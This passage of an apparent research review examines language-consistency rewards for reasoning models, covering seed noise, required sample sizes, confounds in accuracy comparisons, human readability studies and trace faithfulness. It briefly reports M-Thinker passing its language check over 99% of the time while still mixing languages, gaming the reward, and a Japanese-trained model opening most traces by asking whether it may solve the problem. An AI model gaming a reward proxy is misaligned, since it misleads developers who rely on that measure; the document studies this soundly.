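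These gains are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers also scored the network's decisions directly, adding a point for each beneficial or harmful switch it identified correctly and subtracting one for each it got wrong. On the Gaokao problems, where accuracy improved most, this score averaged 0.00014 per switch, with a standard deviation of 0.004 across five ways of dividing the problems, so the network's choices there were no better than neutral. When the researchers trained the network on MATH500 and applied it to the Gaokao problems, the score was slightly negative, yet accuracy still rose by 2.1 points. Much of the improvement must therefore come from something other than well-chosen switches, perhaps chance.

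Lin and Jurgens's correlation between dense switching and wrong answers doesn't settle whether switching harms accuracy either. Li and colleagues' model sometimes switched entirely to English when it was stuck, often without finding the solution. Such switches would correlate with wrong answers even if they did no harm, because the model was already stuck when it switched.

The effect of a complete change of language on accuracy is just as hard to determine, because it differs between benchmarks. The PCS paper tests a method from Qi and colleagues that starts the model's reasoning with "Okay" in the question's language and requires no retraining. On MMATH, this raised the share of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3's steps in the target language from about 7% to 95%, while accuracy rose slightly, from 24.0% to 24.8%. On the mathematics questions in MMLU-ProX, the same method lowered that model's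 accuracy from 45.5% to 37.4%, and the 4-billion-parameter model's from 64.9% to 25.9%.

### How many training runs does a small effect need?

Two training runs can give different scores even if the developer changes nothing on purpose. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found this late in their work on Greek, after they had written explanations for several differences between their training recipes. They then repeated one recipe with new random seeds, the numbers that set the order of the training examples and the starting values of the added weights.

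| Seed | Average accuracy | Logic score | Missing answer line | Median share of Greek letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 56.2% | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7% | 35.6% | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4% | 54.0% | 3% | 100% |

Accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points, and most differences in the language-reward studies are no larger than that. If someone had changed the recipe between the first run and the second, they could easily have blamed the change for the drop. The amount of Greek did not vary, partly because it was already at its maximum.

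Repeating both recipes can separate a real difference from this kind of noise, because random variation tends to average out. Let σ be the standard deviation of accuracy between runs of the same recipe, and Δ the true difference between two recipes. To have a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

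runs of each recipe. The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 1.28 from the 90% chance of detection. The three Greek runs have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, which gives:

| True difference in accuracy | Runs of each recipe |
|---|---|
| 8 points | 7 |
| 4 points | 26 |
| 2 points | 102 |
| 1 point | 407 |

At this level of noise, a single pair of runs can't establish even the eight-point loss from the whole-response bonus, and it provides almost no evidence about the two-point loss from PCS. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos would have needed about 11 runs of each recipe for their largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for one of 3.2 points, but they didn't have the resources for either.

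These numbers are uncertain because three runs are too few to measure σ well. The 95% confidence interval for σ runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so detecting a four-point difference could take from 7 to about 1,000 runs of each recipe. The three runs also used supervised fine-tuning. Two reinforcement learning runs often start from the same fine-tuned model, which removes one source of variation, but they sample different rollouts, which adds another. The Greek result is a reason to repeat language-reward experiments, but it doesn't measure how noisy those experiments are.

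A larger set of test problems would give a more precise score for one trained model, but it wouldn't show what a second run of the same training recipe would have scored. Li and colleagues avoided this problem when they banned English in QwQ's answers, because they compared two ways of using one trained model. Their comparison leaves open whether the ban would have the same effect on another model.

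Kirouane and Petrocheilos found one accuracy effect that seemed larger than the noise when they compared 15 models trained for earlier work. Six had learned only from examples with reasoning, and nine had then trained further on a mixture that included ordinary conversations. The first group averaged 73.6% accuracy and the second 66.7%. Randomly reassigning the models to groups of these sizes would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times. But the groups also used different versions of the training data, and the evidence was much weaker when the researchers compared only models trained on the same version (*p* = 0.125). A planned experiment with the same number of runs would have been more informative.

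### When the comparison changes more than the language

Repeating a flawed comparison makes its result more precise but does not correct the flaw. In an early test by Kirouane and Petrocheilos, a model fine-tuned to reason in Greek scored 17.5 percentage points lower on Greek questions than on English ones. The English questions were an easier mixture, so this gap did not show that the model reasoned worse in Greek. When the researchers used the same questions, required the same language for the final answer and varied only the language of the reasoning, the model scored 1.4 points higher when reasoning in Greek, a difference within the noise.

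The controlled result shows that a large apparent drop in accuracy can come entirely from the choice of questions. It doesn't show that changing the reasoning language never lowers accuracy, because it concerns one model that had already learned to reason in Greek. Llama was still much better at solving Ukrainian problems in English.

Token limits can have an even larger effect. With a limit of 1,536 tokens, the original Qwen model in the Greek study scored 20.8%, because on 670 of 1,000 questions it reached the limit before giving an answer. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it scored 77.2%. A method that shortens traces can therefore raise accuracy without improving the reasoning, and switching to Greek, which takes more tokens, can lower accuracy without making the reasoning worse.

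Token limits might help explain an odd result in the PCS tests. When the researchers simply asked the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to reason in the question's language, its accuracy on MMLU-ProX mathematics rose from 45.5% to 65.4%. The share of steps in that language rose only from about 20% to 25%, which can hardly account for a 20-point gain. All the models had the same token limit, and the instruction may have led Qwen3 to finish within it more often.

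Training can also affect whether a model gives its answer in the format the checker expects. On Greek mathematics questions, Kirouane and Petrocheilos's fine-tuned Qwen scored 83.3%, compared with 92.9% for the original. The fine-tuned model left out the requested answer line in 18.2% of responses, and the original in 3.3%. Among responses that included the line, the fine-tuned model scored 95.8% and the original 96.0%. These last scores may make the fine-tuned model look better than it is if it omitted the line mostly on problems it couldn't solve, but missing lines probably explain much of the gap.

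Changing the form of the question can reverse a result that looks well replicated. All 12 fine-tuned models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos examined seemed to have become worse at common-sense questions, by 3.0 points. When the researchers asked for only the letter of the answer, the fine-tuned models scored 1.7 points higher than the original model. Agreement between the 12 models couldn't reveal the problem with the first question format because it affected all of them.

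Translated tests have a further problem, which is especially relevant to language rewards because most of these studies translate English problems. Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared scores on Greek mathematics problems translated by people with scores on problems translated by a language model:

| Model | Human translations | Machine translations |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 95.6% | 90.7% |
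| Fine-tuned on Greek reasoning | 93.6% | 95.3% |

The original model does better than the fine-tuned model on the human translations and worse on the machine translations. The researchers used the same language model to translate the problems and to write the mathematical reasoning in the training data, so the fine-tuned model had learned from that language model's style of Greek. Checking for copied questions wouldn't reveal this, because the problems were new to the fine-tuned model.

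### What a change in accuracy says about validity

The accuracy lost to a language reward shows what a developer gives up by optimizing for the proxy, but not whether the proxy measures readable reasoning.

Suppose a developer had a perfect measure of whether a Ukrainian speaker who knows no English could follow a trace. An English trace would score zero, so rewarding high scores would also stop the model from using its stronger language. Llama would probably lose much of its accuracy gain, just as it did with the reward for Ukrainian words. The drop in accuracy therefore mainly reflects how much better the model reasons in English than in Ukrainian, and isn't evidence that the share of target-language words is a bad measure.

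The absence of a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the traces became readable, either. A reward can leave accuracy intact because the model has found a way around it, as M-Thinker's did, or because the model already used the target language. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's reinforcement learning runs, the model already reasoned in Greek, and it scored 77.2% both with and without a reward for language consistency.

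A reward could improve accuracy while making the text worse for readers. If the model learned to write terse Greek notes that led it to more correct answers, its share of Greek and its accuracy would both rise, but a student might no longer be able to follow the steps.

Low accuracy can sometimes show that a model's reasoning was useless despite a high share of target-language tokens, as it did for the model that got stuck repeating itself in Japanese. But high accuracy doesn't show that the reasoning was good, because a correct answer can follow an unreadable trace.

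Some studies combine the share and accuracy into one score. The main measure in the PCS study counts only responses that are correct and consistent. On MMATH, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 37.1% on this measure with PCS and 0.1% with accuracy-only training, although the latter produced slightly more correct answers. The combined score is useful to a developer who has already decided to require the target language. It can't show whether the share is a good proxy for readability, because it counts a high share as success by definition.

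Whether the loss of accuracy is worth accepting depends on what readers can do with the traces. In an invented example, a model answers 70% of Ukrainian questions correctly when it reasons in English and 62% when it reasons in Ukrainian. A user who can't read English accepts every answer from the first version, and so believes a wrong answer to 30% of the questions. If the same user can follow the Ukrainian reasoning well enough to catch half of its mistakes, without rejecting correct answers, they believe a wrong answer to only 19% of the questions, even though the second version is less accurate.

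The two versions mislead this user equally often if the user catches 8 of every 38 mistakes, or about 21%. If the user catches fewer because the Ukrainian traces are confusing, the language reward has made things worse on this measure. The accuracy scores of 70% and 62% are the same in either case, so researchers would have to give people the traces and count the mistakes they catch to find out which case applies.

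## What can human judgement show about the proxy?

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that its language consistency reward slightly lowers performance, but justifies the reward by saying that it "aligns with human preferences, making it more readable." Only readers could confirm this, and the paper reports no ratings from them.

### What DeepSeek reports

Guo, Yang and colleagues published a revised version of their work in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). They repeat the preference claim in the supplement, right after the results of their test with and without the reward, but don't report asking anyone to read the two models' traces.

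People did help to shape R1's style. Before reinforcement learning, annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces to sound more conversational, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. The team also filtered out traces with mixed languages and prompted DeepSeek-V3 to translate the reasoning into the language of the question. In the supplement, the team warns that mixing languages can "disrupt comprehension and reduce user satisfaction", again without data. All this is evidence only of what the team expected readers to like.

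The supplement includes R1's ranking on ChatbotArena, a site where people choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Those votes compare R1 with other models, so they can't isolate the effect of one reward.

Scores for intermediate versions of R1 are slightly more relevant. Between Dev1 and Dev2, the team ran the first stage of reinforcement learning, which included the language reward. R1's score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers to general requests, rose from 50.1 to 55.8, but its score on the similar Arena-Hard fell from 77.0 to 73.2. Guo and colleagues say that this stage had limited influence on benchmarks of user preference. The stage also rewarded correct answers, so the language reward may not have caused either change.

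According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, peer review led the team to describe the model in less human terms and clarify technical details, including its training data and safety. The published supplement still contains no ratings for the preference claim.

### Do readers prefer their own language?

Researchers often take for granted that people would rather read reasoning in the language of their question. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* calls this very likely and designs its experiments accordingly. *MET* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in several languages, justifies native-language reasoning on the ground that users can audit only what they understand. But it measures task performance and the percentage of text in the native language, neither of which shows whether a user could audit the reasoning.

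*mR3* (2025), which introduces models that judge other models' responses and explain their judgements, seems to come closest to a human test of the proxy. Twenty native speakers of 12 languages rated reasoning traces on a scale from 1 to 3. Traces from an mR3 model that reasoned in the target language averaged 2.78 for factual correctness and 2.67 for logic, compared with 2.06 and 2.05 for Qwen3-14B. Several raters also said they preferred target-language traces to English ones.

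Those comments support DeepSeek's assumption, but the ratings add little further support. The mR3 model had extra training in judging responses, so its reasoning may have been better in any language. With 20 people and 12 languages, there were also fewer than two raters per language on average. And readers who prefer Japanese to English may not prefer a trace that is 100% Japanese to one that is 95% Japanese, yet a reward for the share still favours the higher percentage after a model has stopped reasoning in English.

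### A study with 100 readers

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, tested whether the reasoning traces that are most useful for training a model are also the ones people find easiest to follow. Their questions gave a short list of facts about a person and asked about things that happened at the same time, such as which job the person held while living in a certain city. The questions were all in English, and they didn't vary the language.

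The study compared four kinds of trace: R1's reasoning, summaries of it in under 100 words, explanations written afterwards, and traces that a program built by picking out the relevant facts. GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries and explanations. For each kind, 25 people in the United States read five examples, each with its question and answer, and rated statements about the reasoning from 1 to 5. At the end, they rated how demanding and frustrating the task was.

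| | R1's reasoning | Summary | Explanation | Built by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I understood the reasoning" | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Consistent with the facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

(The paper calls these figures medians, but whole-number ratings can't have a median of 4.65, so they are presumably averages.)

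Bhambri and colleagues also fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of trace. R1's reasoning produced the highest accuracy in three of the four models, although readers rated it worst. The program's traces, which readers rated best on every question about the reasoning, were among the least useful for training. The researchers conclude that developers should use traces to improve the model and should produce explanations for users separately.

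All four kinds of trace were answers to English questions and presumably almost entirely in English, so their target-language shares would be nearly identical. Yet agreement that each step was easy to follow ranged from 3.46 to 4.84. A reward for English words would not have fixed whatever made R1's reasoning hard to read.

Readers may have found R1's traces harder to read because of their length and not because of how R1 reasoned. The traces are often long, while the summaries had a strict limit, and the study can't separate the two explanations. Some of its statistics are also hard to reconcile. The average ratings for mental demand differ by 1.7 points between R1's reasoning and the explanations, a large gap on a five-point scale, but the reported difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21). The broad result that people found R1's raw reasoning harder to read is more believable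 than the exact figures.

### Liking a trace and finding its mistakes

Suppose a model writes a trace in Ukrainian to work out the price of a 240-hryvnia jacket after a 15% discount. It calculates the discount as 24 hryvnias instead of 36 and concludes, in clear, friendly Ukrainian, that the jacket costs 216. A reader might prefer this trace to a clumsy one with the right answer. They might also find it easy to read and be able to retell every step without noticing the mistake.

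Asking people which text they prefer is quick, but it shows only their preference, which can depend on tone. The DeepSeek team thinks that users find first-person reasoning more engaging, and R1 tends to write "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or used no pronoun. In the supplement, the team acknowledges that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. Emma Jordan, a reinforcement learning researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, told Science News that reading preferences are an imperfect fit for reward-based training because they are subjective (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*).

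Ratings of ease, like the questions about mental demand, measure how much effort readers felt. Readers can find a text easy because it is clear or because they skimmed it. Readers who agree with "I understood the reasoning" are giving an opinion of their own understanding, which may be wrong. Measuring comprehension requires a test, such as hiding the second half of a trace and asking readers what should come next, or asking them why the writer subtracted 36.

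Finding mistakes is harder still, because the reader has to compare each step with what it should have been. That takes time, and a rater whose pay doesn't depend on finding mistakes has little reason to spend it. Raters may be tempted to judge an answer by its fluency instead, since careful writers often write fluently, or by its length, since a long answer looks thorough. Length can also count against an answer, as it may have done for the readers of R1's long traces.

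Visible foreign words could influence ratings in the same way. A bilingual reader may understand a mixed trace perfectly and still mark it down because mixing looks careless. The rating would then support a reward for purity even though the foreign words hadn't made the trace harder for this reader to follow.

### Can a language model replace the readers?

Human readers are slow and expensive, especially in languages with few available raters, so researchers often use a language model as the judge, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos did for Greek grammar. Their judge accepted 13 of 58 answers from NemotronH before fine-tuning and 27 of 57 after.

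An improvement of this size is probably not due to chance. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 42 percentage points. For Gpt-OSS, which went from 32 of 57 to 40 of 58, the interval runs from about −5 to 30, so the improvement could be due to chance. These intervals account for the small number of items, but not for mistakes by the judge.

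The judge made one mistake that mattered. A software bug put a stray marker at the start of Gpt-OSS's answers after fine-tuning, so the judge failed answers that were otherwise correct. At first, fine-tuning seemed to have made the model's grammar worse. After Kirouane and Petrocheilos fixed the bug and ran the judge again, fine-tuning seemed to have improved it. A Greek speaker would probably have seen at once that the sentence after the marker was fine.

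Checking a trace's grammar, even perfectly, would show little about whether it is easy to follow. The jacket trace, for example, has no grammatical errors. A model can judge clarity too, but the result depends on which model is used, as Sullivan and Koller found with their three model readers.

Model judges have another weakness that matters especially for the target-language share. A large model can read both Ukrainian and English, so it can follow a Ukrainian trace that contains an English passage. The user who most needs that passage in Ukrainian knows no English, so a multilingual judge is a poor substitute for that user.

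A safer approach is to have a model judge many texts and people check a sample. *Isolating the Language Shell* (2026) used this approach to check different versions of the same reasoning, including a full translation and a mix of two languages. GPT-4o checked that the content had stayed the same, and two native speakers each of Korean and Chinese then looked for errors it had missed. They found none in the 100 translated samples. Three of the 100 mixed samples had mistakes in names or other entities, but their steps, equations and answers were correct.

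### A readable trace may not explain the answer

People can judge whether a trace makes sense, but they can't tell from reading it whether the model used that reasoning. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. (Bhambri and colleagues' readers also rated "faithfulness", but that meant whether the reasoning had gaps and fitted the facts in the question.)

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tests faithfulness by taking traces that models had written for grade-school mathematics problems, replacing a number in the last sentence with a wrong one, and asking for the final answer. A model that gives the wrong number as its answer has evidently used that sentence. The table shows how often each model did this. The first three models in the table learned by imitating R1's reasoning.

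| Model | English | German | Japanese | Chinese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 56% | 57% | 62% | 71% | 53% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 12% | 43% | 57% | 59% | 60% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 24% | 26% | 31% | 7% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 7% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

A Chinese speaker could correctly identify a wrong number in Qwen3-32B's trace, but in 98% of cases the model's answer would not repeat the mistake. The researchers suspect that the test problems were in Qwen3's training data and that the model had memorized the answers. It could also have calculated the right number from the earlier steps, which would be a sensible use of the trace.

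By contrast, cutting the last third of the trace lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on Chinese problems by 60 percentage points, so the model depended on something in that part. Neither test fully measures faithfulness, but together they show that a model can depend on a trace without depending on every statement in it.

The researchers conclude that models rely on their traces more in other languages than in English. That is true of R1-Qwen-32B in every language they tested, but R1-Qwen-7B copied the wrong number less often in French (46%) than in English. If the pattern held more widely, moving a model's reasoning out of English might make its traces a better guide to its answers. But the experiment compares languages within models that were already trained, and none of these results come from rewarding a model for its share of target-language tokens.

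Another test swapped traces between languages. R1-Qwen-14B answered 26% of Swahili questions correctly with its Swahili traces, and 33% when it got the same traces with the questions in English. Since the traces were identical, something other than the reasoning in them must have affected the answers.

How much this matters depends on why someone is reading. A student can learn from a clear and correct solution even if the model found the answer in some other way, but an auditor who wants to know why a model refused a loan application can't rely on a clear explanation that had no effect on the decision. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan for comparing reasoning across languages, rules out in advance treating visible traces as equivalent to what happens inside the model. Studies of readability should also avoid treating them as equivalent.

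### A test that would bear on the share

None of these studies tests whether rewarding the share makes reasoning easier for users to follow. The training experiment outlined earlier could test this with the right readers and tasks. Researchers would train two copies of a model that often switches out of, say, Ukrainian for the same length of time. Both copies would be rewarded for accuracy, but only one would also be rewarded for the share. Readers would see traces from both copies and from the original model.

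The readers should include some who know only Ukrainian and some who also know English. If English passages are the main obstacle, the reward should help the monolingual readers much more than the bilingual ones. If it helps both groups equally, the training has probably changed something besides the language, such as the order of the explanation. If bilingual readers do worse with the rewarded model, it may have replaced familiar English terms with awkward Ukrainian ones.

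For the preference test, each reader would see two traces for the same question, in random order and without the models' names, and choose the one that is easier to follow. Both traces should reach the correct answer and have about the same number of words, so that readers don't choose one for its correctness or length. The blinding can't be complete because readers will notice any English, so the researchers should not tell them that the study is about language.

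*Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) uses a similar design to compare English traces with traces in other languages. For each language pair, four bilingual annotators read two traces that reach the same correct answer, without seeing any automatic scores. They judge whether the reasoning is the same and whether any difference would change the conclusion of a reviewer checking the answer. This second judgement is closer to auditing than stating a preference is, but the annotators still have to guess how a reviewer would react.

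Researchers could observe the reaction directly with an error-finding task. They would change one step in some of the traces and carry the mistake through to the answer, as in the jacket example, so that readers can't find it by noticing that two numbers disagree. Each reader should see only one trace for each question, because seeing a correct version as well would reveal the mistake. Some traces should contain no mistakes, because otherwise a reader who marked every trace as wrong would get a perfect score. Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the set should also include traces in which the model made its own mistakes.

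The results would show whether readers catch enough mistakes to make up for a loss of accuracy. In the earlier Ukrainian example, they had to catch about 21% of the mistakes.

If the reward makes a model leave out explanations, its traces will be shorter, and matching traces for length and correctness will discard many of the pairs that show the problem. Readers should therefore also see traces drawn at random from each model. Similarly, the planned study of reasoning efficiency will analyse traces by the language the researchers assigned, even if the model didn't comply.

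The experiment could also show whether the English words themselves made the mixed traces hard to check. Researchers would translate the English parts of the original model's traces without changing the reasoning, much as *Isolating the Language Shell* does. If monolingual readers find many more mistakes in the translated versions, the English was an obstacle. If the rewarded model's traces are still harder to check than these translations, the training must have made the reasoning itself less clear.

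### How many comparisons?

If the reward makes no difference, readers should choose the rewarded model's trace about 50% of the time. Suppose the true figure is 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, the researchers need

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.6 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 194$$

independent comparisons. The number 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. The size of the preference makes a large difference:

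| True preference for the rewarded model | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |

A preference of 70% or more is plausible when a monolingual reader compares a Ukrainian trace with an English one. If the traces differ only in a few technical terms, the preference may be closer to 55%, which a small study would probably miss.

The comparisons are independent only if each comes from a different reader and a different question. Twenty people who each judge ten pairs provide 200 judgements, but one person's judgements tend to be similar. If the correlation between judgements by the same person is 0.1, the required number of comparisons is multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, which brings it to about 369, or 37 readers with ten pairs each. Reusing the same questions for different readers would raise the required number further.

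Showing that the reward helps one group more than the other requires more people than showing that it helps at all. If 60% of monolingual readers and 50% of bilingual readers preferred the rewarded model, the researchers would need about 388 independent comparisons in each group to detect the difference. If a different person read each trace, they would also need about 388 flawed traces from each model to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the proportion of mistakes found.

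All these figures come from one pair of trained models. Training runs vary, so the researchers would have to repeat the training as well as the reading to find out whether the results hold more generally.

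## Can the behaviour be had without rewarding the share?

A developer who rewards the share of target-language text can no longer use it as an independent check. M-Thinker passed the kind of language check used in its training more than 99% of the time, and only a stricter measure from another group exposed the mixing. If the share plays no part in training, then training doesn't reward exploiting the counter's faults, so a rise in the share is better evidence of a real change.

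Lundin and colleagues monitored early runs of their Swahili model with a language classifier that they kept out of training. The classifier's rising confidence is therefore more informative than it would have been as part of the reward. The two are still related, since text that overlaps with a Swahili solution will tend to score well on both.

The share still affects training if the developer removes it from the reward but uses it to choose the data. Before reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model on a larger model's target-language responses to English questions, keeping only those that were correct and in the right language. If such a filter discards solutions that write "Cauchy" in Latin letters, the model learns to avoid the name, much as it would with a reward. But the developer applies the filter only once, to another model's finished text.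 A reward is computed on the model's own attempts thousands of times, so training on it offers many more chances to find text that the detector misclassifies.

### Keeping Llama in Ukrainian

The most direct comparison of alternatives is in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*. Its researchers repeated the run in which Llama switched from Ukrainian to English, changing one part of the training each time. Llama solved 53.8% of the Ukrainian GSM8K problems before training. Afterwards, the results were:

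| Change to the training | Accuracy | Ukrainian words | English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy-only reward) | 70.9% | 0.3% | 96.8% |
| Add 0.5 × share to the reward | 62.5% | 81.6% | 16.4% |
| Add 0.5 if the share is at least 50% | 62.1% | 85.0% | 11.9% |
| Discard mostly English rollouts | 63.8% | 88.0% | 13.0% |
| Sample with top-p 0.8 | 64.2% | 81.9% | 11.2% |
| Sample at temperature 0.8 | 65.6% | 81.2% | 16.0% |
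| Train on Ukrainian and Korean | 72.1% | 0.0% | 98.7% |
| Train on Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English | 63.5% | 79.6% | 19.0% |

The program discards English rollouts by rejecting any response in which at least half the words are English and sampling again until the group is full. This still selects for the share, but without rewarding it. Unlike a reward, the filter doesn't push out the last few borrowed terms, because a trace that is 60% Ukrainian passes just as one that is 100% Ukrainian does. The filter requires much more sampling if the model usually reasons in English. If it does so nine times out of ten, each usable rollout takes about ten attempts.

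Narrower sampling can reduce English responses without using the word count. With top-p sampling, the software draws only from the most probable tokens, taking just enough to reach a total probability of *p*. Suppose a response starts with one Ukrainian word 90% of the time and with "Let's" 10% of the time. At a top-p of 0.8, the software never draws "Let's", so there are no English successes to reinforce. Lowering the temperature makes probable tokens more probable. At a temperature of 0.8, the odds of 9 to 1 become 9^1.25 to 1, or about 16 to 1, and "Let's" appears 6% of the time. With a model that usually starts in English, the same settings would remove the Ukrainian rollouts instead.

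Training on more languages gave mixed results. Adding Korean left the model reasoning in English, while adding Korean, Chinese and English mostly preserved its Ukrainian. English questions may have taught the model to keep English reasoning for English questions. The model may also have seen fewer Ukrainian problems, and so had fewer chances to switch. Testing this would require the same number of Ukrainian problems in each run.

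All the changes that preserved Ukrainian kept roughly half to two-thirds of the 17-point accuracy gain. Each change was run only once, and the differences between them are too small to rank them, given how much accuracy varied between seeds in the Greek study. The researchers conclude that narrower sampling is still worse than the language reward, but the run at temperature 0.8 was 3.1 points more accurate than the run that rewarded the share, with nearly the same proportion of Ukrainian words.

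On the harder MATH500 problems, the methods that didn't use the word count kept hardly any of the gain from switching to English. Llama's score rose from 35.6% to 47.6% after the switch. It scored between 35.8% and 37.4% with narrower sampling, and 33.2% with four languages.

### Instructions and opening words

The cheapest approach is to ask the model to reason in the user's language. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested this on six models in 11 languages. They also tried inserting an opening phrase into the reasoning, such as "By request, I will start thinking in French", translated into the requested language. The results for a 32-billion-parameter model that had learned from R1's solutions were:

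| Test | Right language, instruction only | Right language, with opening | Accuracy, instruction only | Accuracy, with opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (MGSM) | 94.0% | 98.8% | 70.2% | 71.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.3% | 96.6% | 40.3% | 33.4% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 46.3% | 97.9% | 25.5% | 17.0% |

The instruction worked on easy problems but failed on more than half of the hard ones. Its success also depended on the language. On AIME questions in Russian, the model reasoned in Russian over 99% of the time when instructed to. On French questions, it reasoned in English 97% of the time despite an instruction to use French.

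An opening phrase is more effective because the model predicts each token from the text before it, and French text usually continues in French. But the phrase gives the model no practice at reasoning in French, which may be why accuracy fell on the harder tests. Users can insert the phrase only if the software lets them edit the start of the reasoning. Qi and colleagues measured the result with langdetect, which labelled each trace with a single language, so some mixed traces could have passed.

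They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on just 100 translated solutions per language. The model used the requested language on nearly all problems for Thai and Telugu and on about 80% for Japanese, but its accuracy fell. Using 250 solutions recovered little of the lost accuracy.

### How a model learned to reason in Greek

Kirouane and Petrocheilos used far more examples and didn't translate the solutions. They had found that asking a translator to translate a chain of thought produced a "tidy summary", without the false starts and corrections that show reasoning taking place. They translated questions from public English datasets, had commercial language models solve them in Greek, and kept the solutions whose answers matched the known ones. Between 60% and 95% of the solutions passed, depending on the dataset.

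This produced most of the 59,107 reasoning examples, of which 38% were in mathematics. The researchers combined them with 58,985 exchanges without reasoning, 91% in Greek and the rest in English. For the models they released, they also paired Greek problems and solutions with English versions and dropped any solution that did not stay in its language, so even this method used a language filter. They trained a small set of added weights (LoRA) in one pass through the data.

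On 5,156 Greek questions, the original Qwen model produced no traces that were at least 90% Greek, while the fine-tuned model produced 5,052 (98.0%). In a separate test, the fine-tuned model reasoned in English on all 1,900 English questions. Its accuracy on the Greek questions was 73.7%, compared with 80.6% for the original, but the choice of seed could account for a difference of that size.

The researchers then trained this model with GRPO, without a KL penalty, on 2,000 prompts: 800 problems, each in Greek and English, and 400 prompts with an explicit instruction about the reasoning language. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7. The limit of 1,536 tokens per response favoured English, if anything, because Greek needs more tokens. Yet without a language reward, 98.22% of the traces on Greek questions were in Greek, compared with 98.02% and 98.06% for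 versions with a language reward and random rewards, respectively.

### Losing English on request

Teaching a model to reason in one language can make it ignore requests to reason in another. When told to reason in English about 1,000 Greek questions, the original Qwen model always did so. An earlier version fine-tuned on Greek reasoning without the English pairs never did, although it still used English for 99.3% of English questions. The model trained with the pairs followed the instruction 44.8% of the time. A further reward for following such instructions raised this to 53.9%, short of the 60% target the researchers had set in advance.

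The drop in compliance depends on the model. Gpt-OSS still followed the instruction to reason in English about a Greek question 95% of the time after training on Greek reasoning alone, but only 62.5% of the time after training with the pairs. All four models released after supervised fine-tuning followed the opposite instruction, to reason in Greek about an English question, at least 83% of the time. A developer who needs both languages would have to test each model in both directions.

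### Why didn't the Greek model collapse?

A strong starting habit can't fully explain why the model kept reasoning in Greek. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model first learned from solutions in five languages, then trained with an accuracy-only reward. The share of its steps in the question's language on MMATH fell dramatically:

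| Language | After supervised fine-tuning | After accuracy-only training |
|---|---|---|
| French | 83.1% | 6.5% |
| Portuguese | 70.5% | 9.0% |
| Japanese | 99.0% | 3.7% |
| Korean | 92.5% | 10.1% |
| Thai | 99.4% | 7.1% |

The Thai habit looked at least as strong as the Greek one, though the two studies use different units. Different success rates are one possible explanation. In the controlled test described earlier, the Greek model was about as accurate in Greek as in English, so English rollouts would have had little advantage. The Qwen3 model solved 65.9% of MMLU-ProX mathematics questions in English but only 54.7% in Thai and 10.0% in Korean. It had also learned from far more solutions in English than in the other languages. Because it trained on all five languages together, a preference for English that began with Portuguese questions could also have spread to Thai ones.

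The Greek run also used a lower temperature, 0.7, than the 0.8 that kept Llama in Ukrainian, and only 16,000 responses in total. Llama switched after about 100 training steps, so a run that stopped before then would have looked stable too.

The choice of model may matter as well. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) compared the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with a version of it that had extensive further training on Japanese text. Both received the same initial supervised training in Japanese reasoning and the same language reward. After 15,000 steps, only 6 of 192 traces from Qwen3 contained any Japanese, and only where the task asked for it. The Japanese-trained version was reasoning in Japanese within a few hundred steps. It continued to do so after a later stage that rewarded only correct answers and formatting, so the Greek result is not unique.

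Jinnai counted a trace as Japanese if it contained at least one character of hiragana, a Japanese script, though the examples in the paper are fully Japanese. The final model used Japanese even when the question was in English, probably because most of its training problems were in English with Japanese reasoning. It also began 84.8% of its traces with a question about whether it was permitted to solve the problem, and a measure of the share of Japanese words would score that question as fully Japanese.

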